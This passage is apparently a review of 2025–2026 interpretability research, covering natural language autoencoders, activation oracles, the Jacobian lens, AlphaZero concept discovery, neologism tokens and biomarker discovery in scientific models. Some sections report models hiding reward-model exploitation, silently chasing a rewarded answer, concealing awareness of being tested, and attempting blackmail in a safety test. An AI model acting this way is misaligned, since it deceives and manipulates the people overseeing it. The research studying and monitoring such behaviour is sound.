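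The descriptions became more informative during training, at least on five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work had found that a smaller Claude model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of the first line. The verbaliser's descriptions of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break suggested that it did the same. They repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but also mentioned some text that didn't exist.

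Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited one of these descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them became a steering vector:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

The researchers scaled Δ to α times the length of the activation at the line break, then added it to that activation. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and instead used "mouse" or "house" about equally often, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

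Steering worked only about half the time, though, and some of the results were odd. One completion added a note in brackets explaining that the line was meant to be funny. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where researchers had previously located the plan. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be at another layer or spread over several positions, or the reconstruction may not be accurate enough.

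This is decent evidence that "rabbit" in the description corresponds to something the model uses. But a vector made by writing "mouse" into a text might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, and used the difference to steer the model as before. It gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the edit seems to have changed how the model interpreted the formula. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public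 version of the model.

### True themes and false details

The verbaliser and the reconstructor might have developed a private code that carried information in the choice of words, their order or the punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code in the spelling or word order would be unlikely to survive translation, so the meaning of the words must carry most of the information.

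Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing the claims that contradicted each other, lowered the FVE much more. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a shorter text contains less. But contradictory claims also help with reconstruction. If a verbaliser can't determine whether a text is a joke or a nursery rhyme, mentioning both may work best, though this is more useful to the reconstructor than to a person who wants an accurate description.

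The specific claims in the descriptions are often false. In one test, the verbaliser described activations from ordinary texts, and Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims about each text and checked them. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the subject right but named a source that wasn't in the text. In general, claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, and alleged quotations and other details were accurate even less often. The false claims were usually still related to the text. As training continues, the FVE rises and the writing gets worse, but the share of false claims stays about the same.

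When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on any single statement.

It may seem strange that a description can be wrong and still produce a good reconstruction, but this is easy to show with invented numbers. Let the first entry of an activation measure how strongly a text concerns Korean history, and the second whether it names King Jungjong. The text names no king, so the activation is (0.9, 0):

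| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A text about Korean history | (0.6, 0) | 0.09 |
| A text about Korean history that names King Jungjong | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.05 |

The second description is false, but training would favour it because the king's name is a strong hint about the subject and so gives a better reconstruction. Something like this may happen in practice. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The effects were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

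### What the verbaliser may add

All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The more interesting claims are about the model, for instance that it has inferred that a user is probably Russian, and reading the text can't confirm them. A verbaliser that correctly identifies the subject of a text may still be wrong about what the model infers from it.

The method could even get the subject right without finding anything the model uses. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even an untrained model almost surely gives different prompts different activations, so an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights might write convincing descriptions of its activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns about this kind of result. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs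 of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analyses found brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because nobody had corrected for the number of places they looked. According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Training a natural language autoencoder on such a network would be a useful control.

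Another difficulty is that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it can take a hint in an activation and draw conclusions that the original model never drew. It also starts with the original model's weights, so it starts out knowing everything that model knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model, the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented University of Oxford study. The autoencoder's training texts didn't include these documents, yet some of its descriptions mentioned the study by name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a success, since the method brought out hidden knowledge. But the activation may have contained only a faint trace of reward models,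 and the verbaliser may have supplied the Oxford study from its weights. An autoencoder for a later layer didn't mention reward models, so the descriptions evidently depend on the activation to some extent.

The best evidence for claims about the model comes from cases where a description led researchers to something they could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began to answer, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of Russian in the prompt. When "vodka" was replaced with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations that ended in five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language each conversation ended in and hardly ever any other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that somebody had translated the prompts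 in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

In a similar case, Opus 4.6 computed a sum using a program rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the program, and a separate method for tracing the influence of individual features supported this. These cases show that descriptions can be a good source of ideas, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose which cases to present, so it isn't clear how many such ideas are wrong.

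### Readers trained on known answers

An alternative is to train a model on descriptions known to be true. Alexander Pan and colleagues did this with LatentQA, a method for answering questions about activations. For example, they tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics in its next reply, and collect its activations during the conversation. A second model then learns to answer questions about these activations, such as how the first model tries to interest the user. The instruction determines the correct answer, so the second model can learn from it directly. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they do better if they first learn to reproduce passages from the original text using its activations.

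A researcher can ask an oracle about a specific property, whereas a verbaliser may never mention it. But the oracle learns from questions with known answers, which are available only for properties that somebody arranged in advance, and it has to generalise from these to everything else. The question can also suggest the answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can say yes because the question makes it plausible. A verbaliser's output is stronger evidence if it mentions Russian unprompted when the text is in English.

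Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for comparison. Rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, invented an explanation about how memorable brand names are. Oracles that began as verbalisers beat those with no earlier practice at reading activations. But a verbaliser fresh from the warm start sometimes made a better oracle than one with further reinforcement learning, and practice at reproducing text worked about as well and took fewer resources. This suggests that reinforcement learning improves the general skill of reading activations less than the rise in FVE would suggest. All the oracles learned from one narrow set of questions, so better training might well change the ranking.

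### The Jacobian lens

The other method of 2026 is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it translates an activation into single words rather than sentences, but it corrects for what the later layers do to the activation.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The number in row i and column j is how much the final state's entry i changes when someone slightly increases entry j of the earlier activation. The table differs from one text to another, so the researchers average it over 1,000 texts, over all positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

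J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

The norm step rescales the vector, as the model does before the unembedding. If J leaves the vector unchanged, this lens is the same as the logit lens. In the spider example, later layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), so J swaps the two entries and the lens correctly gives "spider".

Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words that an activation tends to make the model output in general, not only in the present text. Because t′ includes later positions, these can be words that the model might output later, or would output if asked. An older correction, the tuned lens, also has a matrix for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer without the steps that led to it.

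The Jacobian lens does show the steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the leading number in the lens's output was 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens gave "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". But in roughly the first third of the network, the words it gives are mostly noise.

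Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the texts give very noisy sensitivities, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

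### A small part of the activation

The Jacobian lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction, so researchers can swap one concept for another. If an activation extends 5 units along the direction for "spider" and 1 unit along the direction for "ant", and the two directions are perpendicular, the swap sets these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, though the model had never written "spider". On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the right answer for the substituted concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

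The model seems to determine the animal before it computes the number. Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6". If the direction for "spider" simply contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Most of what an activation contains about a spider lies elsewhere, though. To see which part matters, the researchers obtained vectors for concepts without using the lens, for example by averaging activations from several prompts about the same unnamed thing. They split each vector into a sum of 16 or 25 lens directions and whatever was left over. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 15 per cent of the variation. They then swapped concepts using each part separately:

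| What the researchers swapped | Model names the new concept (among its top five words) | Model reasons from the new concept (top answer) |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The lens part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming column is less surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The other column is better evidence, because there the model has to use the concept to reach an answer that is a different word. The last row also suggests that the remainder works mostly by putting the concept back into the lens directions at a later layer.

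A model can use the same direction for many purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best with countries and worst with number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently, or because its representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the word.

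At any moment, about 25 lens directions are active in the middle layers. Together they never explain more than 10 per cent of the variation in an activation beyond what random directions would. The rest includes a lot of grammar and bookkeeping.

This could be true despite an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for paragraphs of text, partly because the two figures measure different things. A reconstructor can also fill in what a description leaves out. From "a children's rhyme about a rabbit", it can infer roughly what the grammar and bookkeeping of such a text look like. A high FVE would then reflect what the reconstructor has learned about typical activations as much as what the words express.

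### Working without the words

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others developed into a theory about the brain. According to the theory, separate specialised processes do most of the brain's work, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that they all share. The person can then talk about it and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the lens directions play a similar role in a model, but takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

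If so, the model should be able to do some things without them. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read a question about the passage. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so a word's appearance there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

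In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The effect depended very much on the task:

- **Hardly any effect:** multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, judging sentiment or grammar, picking the odd one out, and finding an answer in a passage.
- **Large losses:** questions that need two steps, translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets. With the widest band of layers, two-step questions fell to almost zero.

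School mathematics problems suffered much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

The researchers describe the division as one between automatic and flexible processing. It also seems to closely match the division between choosing an answer and producing one. Most of the unaffected tasks offer a short list of options or contain the answer in the text, while most of the affected tasks require the model to produce something new. Recalling facts doesn't clearly belong to either group, since the model did well on multiple-choice knowledge questions but badly on open trivia questions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the lens directions.

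Another result fits the theory surprisingly well. According to the theory, when the brain receives an ambiguous input, one interpretation suddenly wins and only that one enters the workspace. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the result into ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where the lens begins to give sensible words, the activation was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

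The resemblance is limited because the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions, while information in a transformer moves through the layers once for each token. The theory also requires separate specialised units, and the researchers didn't show that the processing outside the lens directions takes place in such units.

### One word at a time

The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions for a model in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to realise that the two belong together. The researchers have methods for extending the lens to phrases, but think these need more work. Concepts that people have no word for are even harder to identify.

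A list also has no grammar, so if the lens gives "actor", "chef" and "see", the reader can't tell who sees whom. Zhang and McCoy's experiments suggest that the activations do contain this information, so the translation may lose it. At some positions, the top words make no sense.

The paragraphs of a natural language autoencoder don't have these limits, but they take more computation and contain more made-up claims. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of text, which becomes impractical for conversations of more than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix per layer, computed once. Its words are at least tied to measured effects on the model's output, while a verbaliser can write anything that helps its paired model rebuild the vector. It seems sensible to use the paragraphs for ideas about what a model is doing and the lens directions to test some of them,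 though neither method can detect everything.

Anthropic uses both methods in safety audits, partly to check whether a model detects that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it had detected the test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those 10 evaluations, its output never mentioned this. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could attempt blackmail, removing lens directions such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180.

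*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains how such uses have changed the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years, the team mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. A complete account of this kind has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be tractable. Translation is also needed more, because newer models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who read only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore miss more problems, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

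## Can people learn something new from a model's representations?

An ordinary-language description of an activation can only use ideas people already have. If a model had learned something nobody knew, its activations might contain it, but the description might still miss it. The most ambitious attempt to teach people this kind of knowledge comes from chess.

### Concepts from a program that taught itself chess

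AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It isn't a language model, but it also has layers and activations, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many familiar chess concepts from them. It is easier to show that an idea is new in AlphaZero than in a language model, because AlphaZero never saw a human game, while a language model learns mostly from human writing. Answers are also easy to mark in chess, because the program plays better than anyone it might teach.

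Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in the activations, as the linear representation hypothesis would have it. To find directions without labels, they used the fact that AlphaZero searches through possible moves and replies before it plays. From one position, they took the line of play it preferred and a line it rejected. With z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ as the activations after t moves of each line, they looked for the vector v that solves

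minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimising the sum sets most entries of v to zero. Suppose activations have three entries, and the preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1, −1) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after two. If v has to favour the preferred line by at least 1 each time, the solution with the smallest sum is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives no weight to the two entries whose differences change sign. Without a minimum gap, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

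Many of the resulting vectors stand for familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so those trained on the concept's positions had learned more than good chess in general. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

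The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

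Here, a concept is "novel" if it fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, so people may already know it. For example, a grandmaster might understand an idea well but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent in a timed game.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the study. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

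| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these rises and falls across 13 concepts give at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably not luck, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

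Schut and colleagues acknowledge that four people is a very small group, and they describe no control group. After a session of strange computer moves, a strong player may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it, because they already search for unobvious ideas. The experiment with student networks included the comparison that is missing here. A second group of players could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves that nobody had selected with a concept vector. The vectors only determined which positions the grandmasters studied, so without a second group we can't tell whether the vectors helped or whether any good selection of AlphaZero's games would have done as well.

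It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, even though the detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

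Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move that prepares the sacrifice of a pawn next to White's king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common or what makes this a distinct concept. Their method produces no definition, and the grandmasters received no labels. The one who studied these puzzles, whose score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, called the idea useful but "not natural". If the player learned something, it was from examples, without a definition to pass on to others.

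### Words for machine concepts

Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the chess study, also co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues that people need new words for what machines know. The paper assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive reviews and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that it may not. People could also use such words in ordinary sentences, for example to ask for an answer that is good in the machine's sense, but short.

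One objection to coining new words for machine concepts is that people can already describe anything with existing words at sufficient length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that language would be hopeless if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen once machines exceed human abilities, because people would then have no concepts for part of what the machines do. Both replies are reasonable, but as Hewitt and colleagues accept, naming a concept doesn't explain it, so people still have to learn what the new word means.

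The method adds one row to a model's embedding matrix for a new word and trains only that row. In one experiment, Google's Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers. The new word, written as "good" with a small m for "machine", was trained on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When prompts then used the word to request an "extremely good" answer, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This shows that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but anyone could have learned that by reading the scores.

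### Why "lack" means "short"

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a model to define the new words it had learned. In their best example, they trained a new token in the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The training prompts ended by requesting an answer of the kind the token named, and the training answers were each one sentence long. Nothing in the training described the token. When they then asked Gemma for ten synonyms for it, the list included "lack".

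To test this, they put the synonym in place of the token and asked ordinary questions followed by "Give me a lack answer." Gemma's answers shrank from 42.9 sentences on average to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so this one odd word closed 65 per cent of the gap:

(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 0.65

The word "lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger Google model that had never been given the new token, and cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Another of Gemma's synonyms for a single-sentence token, "record", made no difference, so not every strange request has this effect. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms because they work as synonyms for models but not for people.

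People learned this small new fact about a model by asking it. Most of the single-word answers were much less useful. Across seven concepts, the best synonym closed 39 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 92 per cent for the tokens themselves. Some synonyms probably describe the word whose embedding the token started from, and may not reflect the training at all. The token for short texts started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The token that made Gemma overuse the word "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

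Longer definitions did better. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each token and had a Gemini model condense the replies into an instruction. These instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. For a token that produces wrong answers, the instruction had a stronger effect than the token itself. But part of that instruction was to reply with random words or strings of characters, which would produce wrong answers whatever the token meant. A definition can therefore pass the test by having the right effect while being partly wrong, much as a false detail can help to rebuild an activation.

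The researchers also chose all seven concepts themselves, and people already understood them all. Another experiment came closer to a real machine concept. It used a token for answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a quality nobody has a word for. Requests with the token produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt used examples instead. So Gemma could learn the concept from a new word, but the experiment didn't test whether a person could.

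Later work has also used new tokens to teach models rather than people. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a token only on definitions of a concept, such as hallucination, and finds that telling the model to avoid the concept makes the behaviour less common. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a token for an unwanted trait, uses it as the system prompt during further training, and removes it before deployment.

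### Finding what biologists already know

Scientific models are a more promising source of new knowledge because they learn from measurements instead of text. Most results so far rediscover what scientists already knew. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* found features that correspond to known protein families. *Interpreting Evo 2*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, matched features in a model of DNA with standard biological concepts. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026), a materials science paper, reports that the internal representations of models that simulate atoms can predict established measures of chemical bonding.

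Researchers need to test whether a method can rediscover known facts, because they can only check answers they already have. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) reports features that picked out the fins and heads of fish without labels for body parts, and the known markings that distinguish butterfly subspecies. It explicitly leaves the search for unknown traits to future work. Its test on photographs of everyday scenes suggests that such a search could miss a lot, since a plain sparse autoencoder had a reasonably accurate feature for only 26 per cent of the labelled categories, compared with 8 per cent for an older method.

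A feature that matches a known category in some cases may fail in others. One feature in Evo 2 seemed to respond to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a later benchmark, tested this feature on other genomes. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, slightly below the 0.680 of an ordinary classifier built on the same model.

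### A hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease

The best candidate for a new finding is in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Blood contains fragments of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on these fragments and on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help regulate genes. A classifier that used Pleiades's activations could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so the team expected the classifier to rely on it.

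Nine sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, but hadn't systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

The team then set the large model aside and tested the idea directly. Using data from 81 people, they built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, and did the same with other kinds of measurement. They tested these on 25 people from a separate study. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5:

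| Measurements | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is the right approach because the hypothesis no longer depends on anyone's interpretation of a feature, and anybody with blood samples can measure fragment length. The classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it may be detecting something specific to Alzheimer's. But 25 people is a very small sample, and the intervals overlap too much to establish that length works better than methylation. The team that proposed the idea also ran the test. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page seems premature in calling the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

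Goodfire's own report is more careful, saying that fragment length may reflect the disease or may only be correlated with something else, including the way researchers collected the data. This is a serious worry because a model learns the quirks of its measurements along with the biology. The Stowers Institute's *Stowers scientists develop a new way to visualize what AI models learn* (2026) describes how researchers traced a DNA model's predictions back to the individual letters of the sequence that influenced them. They found and removed a technical bias in the data, and they unexpectedly found sequences that mark the boundaries of large folded regions of the genome. Their method works on a model's inputs and outputs rather than on features in its activations, and the institute presents the findings as leads for further investigation.

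So far, no separate team seems to have confirmed a new hypothesis suggested by features inside a scientific model. Fragment length could become the first such case. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way, but independent confirmation would also require another laboratory to fix the 11 measurements in advance and try them on patients whose blood somebody else had collected and processed.
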